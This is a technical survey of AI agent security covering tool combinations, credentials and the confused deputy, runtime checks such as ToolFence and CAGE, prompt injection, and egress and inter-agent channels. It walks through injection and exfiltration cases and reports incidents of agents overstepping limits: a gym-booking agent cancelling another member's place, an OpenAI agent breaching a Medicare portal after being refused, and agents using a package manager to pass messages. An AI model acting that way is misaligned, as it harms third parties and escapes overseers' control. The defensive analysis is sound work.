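The email tool requires a full address and cannot attach files, so the agent has to supply the document's text. A user's request names the file and the client, and the starting set is therefore C_0 = {file name, client's name}. In the first step, read_file adds the document text and find_contact adds the client's address. Both preconditions of send_email now hold, so the second step adds "document disclosed", and the third step adds nothing.

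| Tools connected | Facts added to C_0 | Can the agent disclose the document? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of read_file, find_contact or send_email | At most the text or the address | No |
| read_file and find_contact | Text and address | No |
| read_file and send_email | Text | No |
| find_contact and send_email | Address | No |
| All three | Text, address, disclosure | Yes |

The company can prevent the disclosure by removing any one of the three tools. It can also restrict send_email to colleagues' addresses, but then the assistant can no longer write to clients. Whether the disclosure is possible also depends on the information the assistant starts with. If the user's request had included the client's address, the assistant could have disclosed the document without find_contact.

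*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves, with only three facts and one rule, that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. If a forbidden result requires both u_1 and u_2, an agent with only u_1 is safe and so is an agent with only u_2, but together they can produce the result. In the office example, one agent might have read the document while another had looked up the address. A reviewer could correctly judge each agent safe on its own, yet the pair could disclose the document. If every rule had a single precondition, combining safe agents in this way could not create a danger.

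Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied how privileges combine for decades. As evidence that the pattern is common in agents, he reports that he examined 900 task records from two public benchmarks and that 42.6% of them contained a step with joint preconditions. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure does not show how often tools combine dangerously. A provisional patent covers the method, and no independent researcher seems to have repeated the measurement.

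The closure is quick to compute, in time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. Spera also claims that it is computationally hard to decide whether a dangerous combination is minimal, meaning that removing any one member makes it safe. This appears to be a mistake, because an engineer can compute the closure once for the whole combination and once with each member removed. The difficulty is that there may be very many minimal combinations. If a forbidden result takes ten steps and either of two tools can perform each step, there are 2^10, or 1,024, minimal combinations.

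The closure shows only which results are possible. Some of these are authorised, so someone still has to specify which are forbidden. The closure also depends entirely on having complete rules, which are hard to write for a long and changing tool list.

### The same effect through another tool

Withdrawing one tool blocks a disclosure only if no other tool has the same effect. If the company in the office example withdrew send_email, the other tools in the suite of 24 that *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* classifies would still let the assistant disclose information. It could put text in the description of a calendar event and add an outside participant, or use share_file to disclose a document in one step.

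Removing a tool from an agent may not remove the tool's effect if the agent still has a shell, because a shell can start other programs and many of those do what the removed tool did. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) listed the tools in one session of a coding agent and grouped their effects into ten kinds. The shell could still produce five of the ten after he removed every named tool for them. This is one author's count of a single session, so the proportion may be quite different elsewhere.

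An approved command can have effects that its name doesn't suggest. *Shall We Approve? (2026)* describes two tasks in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was in a mode that approves actions automatically and ran exactly the command the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database migration also deleted three tables. An approval system that first ran each command in isolation and examined the changes caught both problems. It caught the second because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

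The rules can easily omit such effects too. Babu and Iyer had a language model infer contracts from documentation and from records of the state before and after each call. Their system accepts only effects from a vocabulary fixed in advance, so the contract would omit any effect that nobody had thought to name. It is therefore safer to start with the forbidden effects and ask which connected tools could produce each one. A shell usually could, unless something outside it prevents the effect.

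### Small actions that add up

A company lets an agent answer a supplier's questions about deliveries. Each reply contains one customer's name and address, which the supplier needs. Every reply is authorised and the tool works as expected, but after 5,000 questions the supplier has most of the company's customer list, which nobody agreed to hand over.

The closure misses this because it records only whether a fact holds. "The supplier has a customer's address" is true after the first reply, and the remaining 4,999 replies add nothing to the set. To catch the problem, the state s must include the number of replies sent so far, n, and a further reply is authorised only while n is below some limit N. Reply N + 1 then falls outside A_auth(s), even though it looks the same as the reply before it.

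In their review of authorisation for agents, Surapani and colleagues call such limits aggregation bounds and name them among the main unresolved gaps. *AGATE (2026)* describes a partial remedy, a ledger that counts repeated requests to cross a security boundary. The ledger counts requests that came up for review, including repeats that the system sent on for approval, so its total can exceed the number of completed actions.

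The company also has to decide what to count. A ledger that groups only identical requests would count 5,000 replies about different customers as 5,000 unrelated events. If each agent or session keeps its own total, several can together exceed the limit while each stays below it. A single total for the supplier avoids both problems, but N still has to be high enough for a busy week. An agent can therefore release N addresses before the limit takes effect.

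### Tools that arrive during the task

An engineer who checks the tool list before a task starts may see only part of it. In Takashita's inventory, 30% of the tools were visible at the start of the session, and the agent could load the rest later. Projects can also add tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* explains that many agent programs read configuration files inside a code repository, and that these files can declare additional MCP servers. The detector evaluated in that paper misses these servers because it reads only the files in the user's profile.

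A new tool can look harmless and still make an unauthorised action possible. Suppose the company approved the office assistant with read_file and send_email, but no way to find an outside address. A colleague later connects find_contact, which only reads. A policy that automatically approves read-only tools would accept it, but it supplies the missing precondition, an outside address, so the assistant can now disclose the document. The engineer should therefore check what a new tool makes possible in combination with the tools already connected. If any of the new tool's preconditions can't be met, it adds nothing yet, but a later tool may meet them, so the engineer should repeat the calculation with every addition.

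A tool's effects can also change while its interface stays the same. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents (2026)* gives the example of a service that begins sending data to a new recipient. The paper proposes comparing descriptions of a tool's effects between versions, using code changes and observed network traffic. Nobody can do this fully for an outside service whose code they can't inspect.

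An agent with a shell can create a new tool by writing and running a program, without going through a protocol. Agents also already help write many of the tools that other agents use. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the MCP servers created in January 2025 and in 62% of those created in February 2026. He expects his method of counting public tools to stop being useful if agents start building their own as they need them.

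### What narrow tools cost

The obvious objection to narrow tools is that they make an agent less useful. Someone has to foresee a need before building a narrow tool for it, while a shell can also handle unforeseen tasks. General-purpose tools are popular in Stein's download figures, which suggests that users value this flexibility.

In one comparison, adding narrow tools to a shell made little difference to how often agents succeeded at repairing code. Liu and Han compared Claude Code, which has a shell and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. Averaged over four models on 445 tasks, the success rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Because both agents had a shell, the result is only weak evidence about how well an agent would do with narrow tools alone.

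Liu and Han cite an earlier study by Yang and colleagues (2026) that bears more directly on the objection because it restricted which tools agents could use. The restrictions changed costs, depending on the agent and the kind of task, but pass rates stayed tied. A small test can miss a real loss, however. Liu and Han estimate that comparing two harnesses on 45 tasks detects a 12-point difference only about half the time.

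Babu and Iyer tested agents on 102 office tasks involving calendars, email and documents, with a library of 100 tools. When the harness used contracts to show the model about one tool per step, agents completed 98% of the tasks with inferred contracts and 99% with hand-written ones. They processed about a tenth as much text as when all 100 tools were shown. The tasks and tools were synthetic, and each task had a known correct sequence, which favours this approach. Showing one tool at a time would not by itself prevent the disclosure in the office example, because the document text stays in the agent's context after read_file is no longer shown.

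These results suggest that an agent loses little usefulness with narrow tools when its work is predictable. They provide much less evidence about open-ended work, where the loss would come from requests that nobody planned for. A company could measure this loss by recording which shell commands its agent uses over a month, replacing the common ones with narrow tools, and counting the tasks that then fail.

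## Permissions and credentials

A tool determines what requests an agent can send, and the credential attached to a request largely determines whether the receiving system accepts it. Two companies could give their agents the same database tool, but one agent might be able to read only a single client's orders while the other could read everyone's, because their permissions differ. These permissions can be much wider than anything a user has authorised.

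### How authority widens on the way to a tool

Suppose a salesperson asks her company's assistant to summarise one client's orders from last month. Her request authorises it to read that client's records until the summary is done. The company has 1,000 clients, and she may view the 25 she looks after. Which records the assistant can read depends on the credential its database tool uses.

| Credential on the call | Client records it opens | How long it works |
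|---|---|---|
| Issued for this request | 1 | Ten minutes |
| The salesperson's own login | 25 | Until she logs out |
| A token for the assistant's shared account | 1,000 | 90 days |

An agent that inherits the salesperson's login can do anything she can do in the database, which may include changing orders. The company may prefer to give the assistant its own service account, shared by all users, because then there is only one account to set up. But that account needs access to every record that any employee might ask about, including 975 that this salesperson is not allowed to view. Every request also reaches the database under the same identity, so the database can verify that a request came from the assistant, but not whether the person behind it is allowed to see the record.

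Long-lived tokens keep granting access after it is no longer needed. The 90-day token still works after the assistant has finished the summary, and after the salesperson has moved to another team. Anyone who copies it in those 90 days can use it too.

Sub-agents can widen access further. Let S_0 be the set of actions that the user may delegate, S_1 the set that the main agent receives, S_2 the set that its sub-agent receives, and so on. In this notation, the rule from Surapani and colleagues that no agent can pass on more authority than it received becomes

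S_0 ⊇ S_1 ⊇ S_2 ⊇ …

The shared account breaks this rule at the first step, because the assistant can read records that the salesperson cannot. Following the rule is still not enough, because it allows neighbouring sets to be equal. If the assistant asks a sub-agent to draw a chart and passes on a copy of its own token, the sub-agent gains no access that its parent lacked, but it can now read 1,000 clients' records to plot one column of figures. To narrow the access, someone has to work out which actions the sub-agent's job needs and grant only those that the parent is also allowed to take.

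### The confused deputy

A program with wide authority can end up using it for someone who lacks it. Hardy (1988) gave the standard example in *The Confused Deputy*. An operating system let a compiler write to a system directory so that the compiler could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That user had no right to overwrite the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so the compiler wrote the output over the billing records.

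The compiler had authority from both the system's owners, for whom it wrote statistics, and the user, for whom it wrote debugging output. When it asked to open a file, it did not specify whose authority it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

The assistant with the shared account is in the same position. If the salesperson asks about a colleague's client, the database checks the assistant's rights and returns the records. She may not know that they are off limits to her. An outsider could also exploit the account by planting text in an order note, a form of prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions in content from a tool.

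An agent is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler's code handled the user's file name and the statistics file as separate values, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. A language model processes the user's request, the order notes and the tool results together, with no guarantee that it will keep their authority separate. Software outside the model therefore has to track where each value came from.

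### Least privilege and authority per request

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out design principles that security engineers still use. Under least privilege, the compiler could have written to its statistics file but not to the rest of the directory, so it could not have destroyed the billing records. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on the remembered result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If a database checks the assistant only when it connects at 9:00, the assistant can keep reading after a manager withdraws the salesperson's access at 9:05.

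These principles alone do not prevent the confused deputy problem. The operating system in Hardy's story checked the access, but against the wrong party's rights. Least privilege also leaves the assistant's shared account with access to all 1,000 clients, because the assistant needs all of them to serve the whole sales team.

Hardy's remedy was to attach the authority to the request. A capability combines a reference to an object with the right to use it. The user would have had to hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have had no such capability to give. The company could issue the assistant a short-lived credential for each task, limited to what the salesperson may see, and remove the shared account's standing access. The assistant could then no longer read the records of a colleague's client on her behalf. This requires a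 database that accepts such narrow credentials and a service to issue them. The assistant could also still misuse whatever the credential covers, such as by reading the records of another of her 25 clients.

### A check at the moment of the call

A check on each tool call can restrict an agent to less than its credential allows. Surapani and colleagues list what such a check should receive: the chain of principals, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the material behind the call came from. The check compares these with the policy and the authority delegated for the task, and returns a decision before the tool runs.

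*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) presents a check of this kind against prompt injection. In the main example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. While doing this, the agent reads an attacker's message that gives a different account number. Both payments use the same tool and the same amount, so a filter that checks only the tool's name would allow either one.

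Before the agent starts, a separate language model turns the user's request into a list of capabilities. It receives only the request and trusted descriptions of the tools, so the attacker's message cannot influence the list. Each capability specifies a tool, a permitted effect, where the arguments must come from, the stage of the task when the call is allowed, and a budget. For the bill, the list permits one payment of $100 to an account number taken from the named file.

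When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary software traces the account number to its source and compares the call with the list of capabilities. It uses a guarded coloured Petri net, a diagram of states and transitions in which a step can occur only if the right markers are present and its conditions hold. A call that matches a capability goes ahead, and one that violates a capability fails and is recorded for audit. If the list lacks a capability, another isolated model assesses whether the user's request needs it, and the software then checks any capability that model grants. The software would therefore allow one payment to the account in the bill, but refuse a payment to the attacker's account or a second payment of the same bill.

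Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the material they read. With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the share of successful attacks from 21.2% to 0%. When no attack was present, task completion fell by 2 percentage points. In a timed subset of runs, tasks took 1.63 times as long, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL, an earlier defence that runs the agent's plan in a custom interpreter. Across four benchmarks and four models, ToolFence had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 15 combinations of benchmark and model.

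These are good results for a modest trade-off, but the 0% applies only to the attacks in one benchmark. The design also depends on every call passing through a trusted controller, so it offers no protection if the agent can reach the payment service some other way. It establishes where an account number came from but not whether the number is correct, so if someone had altered the bill itself, the payment would still match the capability.

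### When the returned record may be wrong

Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026), in *CAGE*, address the problem of tools returning well-formed records that are slightly out of date or attributed to the wrong source. In about 44% of the matched pairs they examined, whether an action was safe depended on what the tool had returned, so no check that ignored the record could have judged both cases in the pair correctly.

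In the worked example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction after a tool returns a risk score of 0.46, labelled as a credit check. The policy allows approval at scores up to 0.60 for a credit check, but only 0.52 for a sanctions screen. Even after validation, the label could be wrong and the true score could be up to 0.10 higher.

| What the record might really be | Highest plausible score | Limit | Approve? |
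|---|---|---|---|
| Credit check, score correct | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Credit check, score out of date | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Sanctions screen, score correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Sanctions screen, score out of date | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

An ordinary check looks only at the record as it stands and approves the transaction. A more careful check might test separately for a wrong label and an outdated score, and it would also approve the transaction. CAGE tests combinations of these errors and approves a transaction only if every combination is safe, so it sends this one to a person for review.

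Delattre and colleagues report that CAGE eliminated the wrong approvals that ordinary checks made within the allowed margin of error, while leaving "a useful fraction of decisions autonomous". In the example, an ordinary check approves credit-check records up to 0.60, but CAGE can approve them only up to 0.52 − 0.10 = 0.42. Every accurate credit-check record that scores between 0.42 and 0.60 therefore goes to a person, even though the policy would have allowed it. Delattre and colleagues prove that any sound check must withhold approval near the limit, so better validation would narrow that band but not remove it.

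Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often labels and scores are wrong at the same time, which CAGE does not measure in real deployments. CAGE also does not cover fabricated records or a compromised source.

### The receiving system's own checks

ToolFence and CAGE both run on the agent's side. If the service that receives a request fails to check it, even an agent with a narrow credential can affect other people's data.

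On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had interfered with a gym's waiting list. The user, identified only as Andrew, was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude. He asked the agent to book a popular class, and it reserved places months further ahead than the gym's rules permitted. He was fourth in the queue for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent removed the person in first place, then told Andrew it could not put them back.

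According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System*, the gym's website displayed booking limits that the underlying system did not enforce, and nothing checked whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* calls this kind of weakness broken object level authorisation. The service should cancel a booking only if the request comes from the member who made it or from a member of staff with the power to cancel it.

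The explanation appears to rest mainly on what the agent told Andrew. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, issued a statement the next day that relays ABC's account without adding technical findings. If the explanation is right, the booking service was the confused deputy, because it could cancel any booking and cancelled this one for a member who had no right to cancel it. Least privilege on Andrew's side would have done little to prevent this, because an assistant that manages his bookings has good reason to cancel some of them.

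The Directorate attributes the incident partly to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. It advises users to review and approve agents' actions, and online services to authenticate their users appropriately. Authentication would not be enough here, because a service that correctly identifies the member making a request can still cancel someone else's booking if it doesn't check who owns the booking.

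An earlier incident in Australia required no account. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface without requiring an account or password (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

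Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed, so the official accounts agree that the server failed to limit what a member of the public could make it do. They are less precise about the refusals the agent met first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks had been telling the agent "no", and his deputy, Richard Marles, said that it broke in after the portal refused it certain information. On that account, the portal had closed one route but left another open, and the agent kept looking until it found the open one.

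Services Australia did not detect the access. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August but did not notify the agency until 10 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government has since accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, including one to require AI companies to report such incidents immediately.

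A company that lets an agent use outside services usually cannot inspect how those services check requests. A_exec(s), the set of actions open to the agent, includes whatever those services would accept, whether or not their owners intended it. A list of the agent's credentials will therefore miss some of these actions. If the company has not tested a service, it is safer to assume that the service may not enforce the limits it displays than to rely on them.

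### Granting access step by step

An engineer can apply least privilege only if they know what a task needs, and this may be impossible to know before an agent starts work. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user wants to reply to an email and attach a particular file from a cloud drive. To find the file, the agent may need to search the drive and open several others first. A plan made in advance could easily omit the search, and if every step missing from the plan were refused, the email would go unanswered. Granting access to the whole drive from the start would avoid this problem but abandon least privilege.

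The usual response is to start with little access and add more as needed. ToolFence does this when it sends a missing capability for review, and its loss of only 2 percentage points on AgentDojo suggests this can work for tasks of that kind. In the email example, the reviewing model could allow a search for the named file without allowing the agent to delete or share anything.

A reviewing model has to interpret the same vague request as the agent did. If a user writes "triage these tickets", a later decision about whether to close duplicates can take the tickets' contents into account, but the user still hasn't said whether they want duplicates closed. Li and colleagues note that the reviewer's decisions depend on which model is used. Asking the user would resolve the ambiguity but interrupt them.

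External instructions make the reviewer's decision harder. Li and colleagues describe a website that emails the user a one-time login code and tells the agent to fetch it. An agent that ignored all external instructions could not log in. But a hostile site could send much the same instruction, so the reviewer has to consider whether the user asked to log in to this particular site. A request such as "find me the cheapest flight" may not make that clear.

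Permissions that are each reasonable can also give an agent too much access in total, for example if the office assistant obtained its file, contact and email tools one at a time. The reviewer therefore has to judge each new permission together with the permissions the agent already holds and what it has read. A budget can limit repetition within a task. But ToolFence creates new authority for each task, so an agent that answers one question per task could still release a whole customer list unless something else keeps a running total across tasks.

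A grant can be narrower than the credential behind it. ToolFence might allow the sales assistant to read one client's records while the database tool still holds a token that gives access to all 1,000 clients' records. If a call bypasses the check, for example because the agent has a shell and finds the token in a file, it can read any of them. To prevent this, the database has to issue a new credential with each grant and stop accepting it when the step ends. Otherwise, the harness may record access as being granted step by step, but the database would accept requests for any client's records from the start.

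## Communication channels into, out of and between agents

An agent's communication channels are the routes by which information reaches it, leaves its environment or passes to another agent. Credentials control which records the agent can open, but what it does after reading them and where their contents go depend on its channels. Companies set up some channels on purpose, such as a chat window or an email tool, while others come with a tool that somebody connected for a different reason.

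### Text that acts as an instruction

Suppose a company's support assistant is summarising a customer's ticket. The ticket reports a broken printer and includes an instruction to send another customer's invoices to a new address. Although the company regards the ticket as data, the harness puts it in the same prompt as the employee's request, and the model chooses its next step based on the whole prompt. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much weight it deserves. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" for this problem, after SQL injection, an older weakness in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

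Developers can make an injected instruction less likely to work by training models to give less weight to instructions in tool results, or by having the harness mark outside text as untrusted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that such defences generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

Any text that reaches the prompt can carry an injection. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish direct injections, which the user supplies, from indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as a web page, a code repository or a tool's result. An injection can also stay in an agent's memory and take effect during a later task. An engineer can map these inward channels by listing every source that feeds the prompt and noting who can write to each one. Anyone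 who knows a mailbox's address can write to it, for example. Only employees can edit an internal handbook, but if they paste customers' emails into it, customers can get text into it too.

The customer who wrote the ticket cannot open anyone else's invoices, so the attack relies on the assistant's access, as in the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues recommend drawing two graphs. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. A ticket system belongs in both because the agent needs permission to read it and the text in it can influence what the agent does. When the assistant proposes to send the invoices, the delegation graph shows that it has the necessary access. Only the provenance graph shows that the instruction came from a ticket, so a check that uses only the delegation graph would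 allow the invoices to be sent.

### Removing one of three conditions

Willison's condition for data theft by prompt injection has three elements: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In the notation used earlier for tools, it is a rule with joint preconditions:

{private data, untrusted content, a way out} → theft possible.

Removing any one element blocks the theft. An engineer has to check for each element, because a single tool can supply all three. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone could file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

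According to Willison, companies that fixed such flaws in their own products usually did so by blocking the outbound channel. He is sceptical of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts (1 − 0.95^14). An attacker who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts to reach the same odds.

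Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this reasoning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously, and its actions should at least be approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way. Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's email. Each way of applying the rule has a drawback for the user.

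| Property removed | What the developer changes | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from strangers |
| B | The assistant runs without the user's private mail | Help that draws on earlier messages |
| C | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft | Unattended replies to strangers |

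Property C in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's condition that an agent can send data out, because it also includes any change of state. Suppose instructions on a web page cause a coding agent to delete a project's files. No data has been stolen, so Willison's condition does not cover the case, but Meta's rule does if the project counts as a sensitive system.

An agent that follows Meta's rule can still cause harm. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a page that describes Meta's diagram, the diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which is too generous. An agent with B and C can do serious damage without any injection, as in the FORGE-BENCH experiments, where agents broke limits with no attacker present. An agent with A and B can give its user a false summary written by an attacker, and the user may act on it. An agent with A and C can harm outsiders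 by posting on public websites and contacting strangers. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in a response, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

The rule also depends on classifying inputs correctly. If a trusted friend forwards a stranger's email, the assistant reads the stranger's text under the friend's name.

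Meta allows an agent to change from one combination to another during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Text from the web would still be in its context, so the developer should also remove its ability to change those systems. Otherwise an injection from the web could still make the agent corrupt a database, even though the agent could not send the data anywhere.

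### Keeping outside text away from the planner

Another approach lets the agent handle untrusted text but prevents that text from choosing the agent's actions. Willison proposed a version of this, the dual-LLM pattern, and Debenedetti and colleagues developed it further in CaMeL (2025). Peters-Gill and colleagues explain the design using the example of a user who wants an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a named employee.

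A planning model receives only the user's request and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the employee. A quarantined model with no tools reads the notes and writes the summary. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks any security policies before each tool call.

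If the notes contain an instruction to email them to an outsider, the quarantined model may write something strange in the summary, but the program still has no step that emails an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the planner's branches runs, but cannot add a new one.

This separation does not protect the data itself. An injection could make the summary false, or redirect the email if the program took the recipient's address from the notes. The security policies exist for such cases. A policy might block the program from sending anything derived from private notes to a recipient who has no right to read them.

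Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on tasks involving several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it. They configured no security policies, so the separation alone produced the improvement.

CaMeL works best when the planner can predict the steps. Prediction is harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planner is not allowed to see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete set of branches in advance for events such as a cookie notice appearing. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 conditional branches, compared with 5 and 4 for the office-style tasks used in earlier tests of CaMeL. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier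 models. This loss is far larger than ToolFence's loss of 2 percentage points on simpler tasks, although the benchmarks differ.

Foerster and colleagues also found that an attacker could steer the agent along a harmful branch that was already in its plan. For example, a page might contain an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. If the plan includes closing cookie notices, the agent clicks on the advertisement. A security policy does little to prevent this, because a click at a given position could have any effect. The design cannot handle some tasks at all, such as carrying out the instructions in an email, because the planner cannot read the email and so cannot write the plan.

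Private information can also leak through which branch of a plan an agent follows. Suppose a plan opens one web page if a contract mentions a merger and another if it does not. Neither request contains any text from the contract, but anyone who sees which page the agent opened learns whether the contract mentions a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that labels that track data but ignore these choices are not enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to label the choices too, but the analysis does not model that mode.

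A single yes-or-no choice reveals little, but twenty can convey any six-digit login code, because they distinguish 2^20 (1,048,576) possibilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) reports that Microsoft's FIDES, a related design, has an option to let values such as yes or no past a policy because their influence is bounded, though its evaluation left the option off. The bound applies to each value, so a company that turns the option on also needs to limit how many values can pass.

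In October 2025, Meta called prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models. In its August 2026 guide, *Agent security in the enterprise*, OpenAI still told companies to assume that an agent's context is untrusted. Designs such as CaMeL offer a firmer guarantee than training or filtering, but it covers only which steps an agent can take and applies mainly to tasks that someone can plan before reading the data.

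### Ways out that nobody labelled as messages

Egress is any route by which data or requests leave the environment in which the agent runs. Many of these routes are tools that look up outside information. Such a tool may be described as read-only, but every request it makes also sends information. For example, an assistant that looks up the weather for a postcode sends that postcode to the weather site.

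| What the agent does | What carries the data | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a web page | The address it requests | The site's owner |
| Includes an online image in its reply | The image's address, when the user's screen loads it | The image's host |
| Gives the user a link | The link's address, if the user clicks | The site's owner |
| Requests a software package | The package name | Whoever runs the package service |
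| Looks up a domain name | The name itself | Whoever answers queries for that domain |
| Saves a file in a shared folder | The file's name and contents | Everyone with access to the folder |

Willison regards any tool that can make a web request as a possible way for data to leave, including one that only loads images or offers links. In a later case he describes, the company PromptArmor showed that a poisoned web page could lead the agent in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by visiting a malicious site. This was possible because the browser could open an address the agent had composed, and the environment also contained secrets.

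Searching the tool list for words such as "send" or "post" will miss most of these routes. OpenAI's guide suggests looking at an agent's reach, meaning the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. For each destination, the modeller can ask what a request contains, who chooses its wording, who can read it on arrival and what the destination does next. For example, a file-transfer site may email the recipient of an upload, so an agent with a browser but no email tool can still send email.

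The modeller then has to consider the routes together with the data. OpenAI singles out two combinations: access to sensitive data with a way to send it outside, and a shell with unrestricted egress, which can bypass controls on other tools. It also notes that requiring approval for an agent's outgoing messages does not prevent disclosure through another permitted route. For example, a manager might approve every email the support assistant sends, but the assistant could still use its browser to send out invoice numbers in web addresses.

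A tester can check the resulting list by putting a unique, harmless phrase in a file, having the agent use each tool on the file, and searching the outgoing traffic for the phrase. This will find routes that the diagram omits, but it will miss a route if the tool encrypts or rewrites the text, so finding nothing is weak evidence that no route exists. OpenAI notes that an update may give a connector a new destination, which is a reason to repeat the test after each update.

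Developers can close these routes without cutting the agent off from the web. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed. The agent can then open a hotel's page from a trusted list of search results, but cannot leak a passport number by adding it to the address. It can still leak a little information through its choice of page.

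A list of permitted websites offers weaker protection if the public can publish on those sites. A company may allow its agent to reach a code-hosting service because its own projects are there, but an attacker can open an account on the same service. The rule would need to restrict the agent to the company's account, which it cannot do if it checks only the website's name.

### When one agent's output becomes another's instruction

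A main agent often delegates to a sub-agent through an ordinary request, which the sub-agent treats as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this handover can undo CaMeL's protection.

In one system of three agents, each agent used CaMeL. A user asked the main agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants on Slack, a messaging service. A database agent retrieved the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the main agent both kept to their plans, because their planners never saw the records.

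The main agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent's planner received the request as trusted input, including the planted instruction, and wrote a plan to send the summary to both Julie and the outside address. Every agent kept the separation within its own boundaries, but the label that marked the text as untrusted was lost when the text passed between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They show that, under mild assumptions, any system of this kind with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted content lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each agent has it.

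The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into trusted instructions, which the receiving planner can read, and untrusted values, which are hidden from it. The attack success rate was 0.0%, compared with 0.2% when the agents used CaMeL individually. Few of the benchmark's attacks got through individual CaMeL, so the worked example is better evidence of the weakness than the average success rate. Agents complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop is smaller for more capable models.

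### Shared storage as a channel

Agents can also communicate without addressing each other. If one run can write to a store and another can read it, information can pass between them, whether the store is a folder, a database, a package cache or a public website. Let W_i be the set of stores that run i can write to and R_j the set that run j can read. There is a channel from i to j whenever

W_i ∩ R_j ≠ ∅,

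provided that run i writes before run j reads. The definition does not mention the purpose of the store. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI's agents used an internal package manager as a message board.

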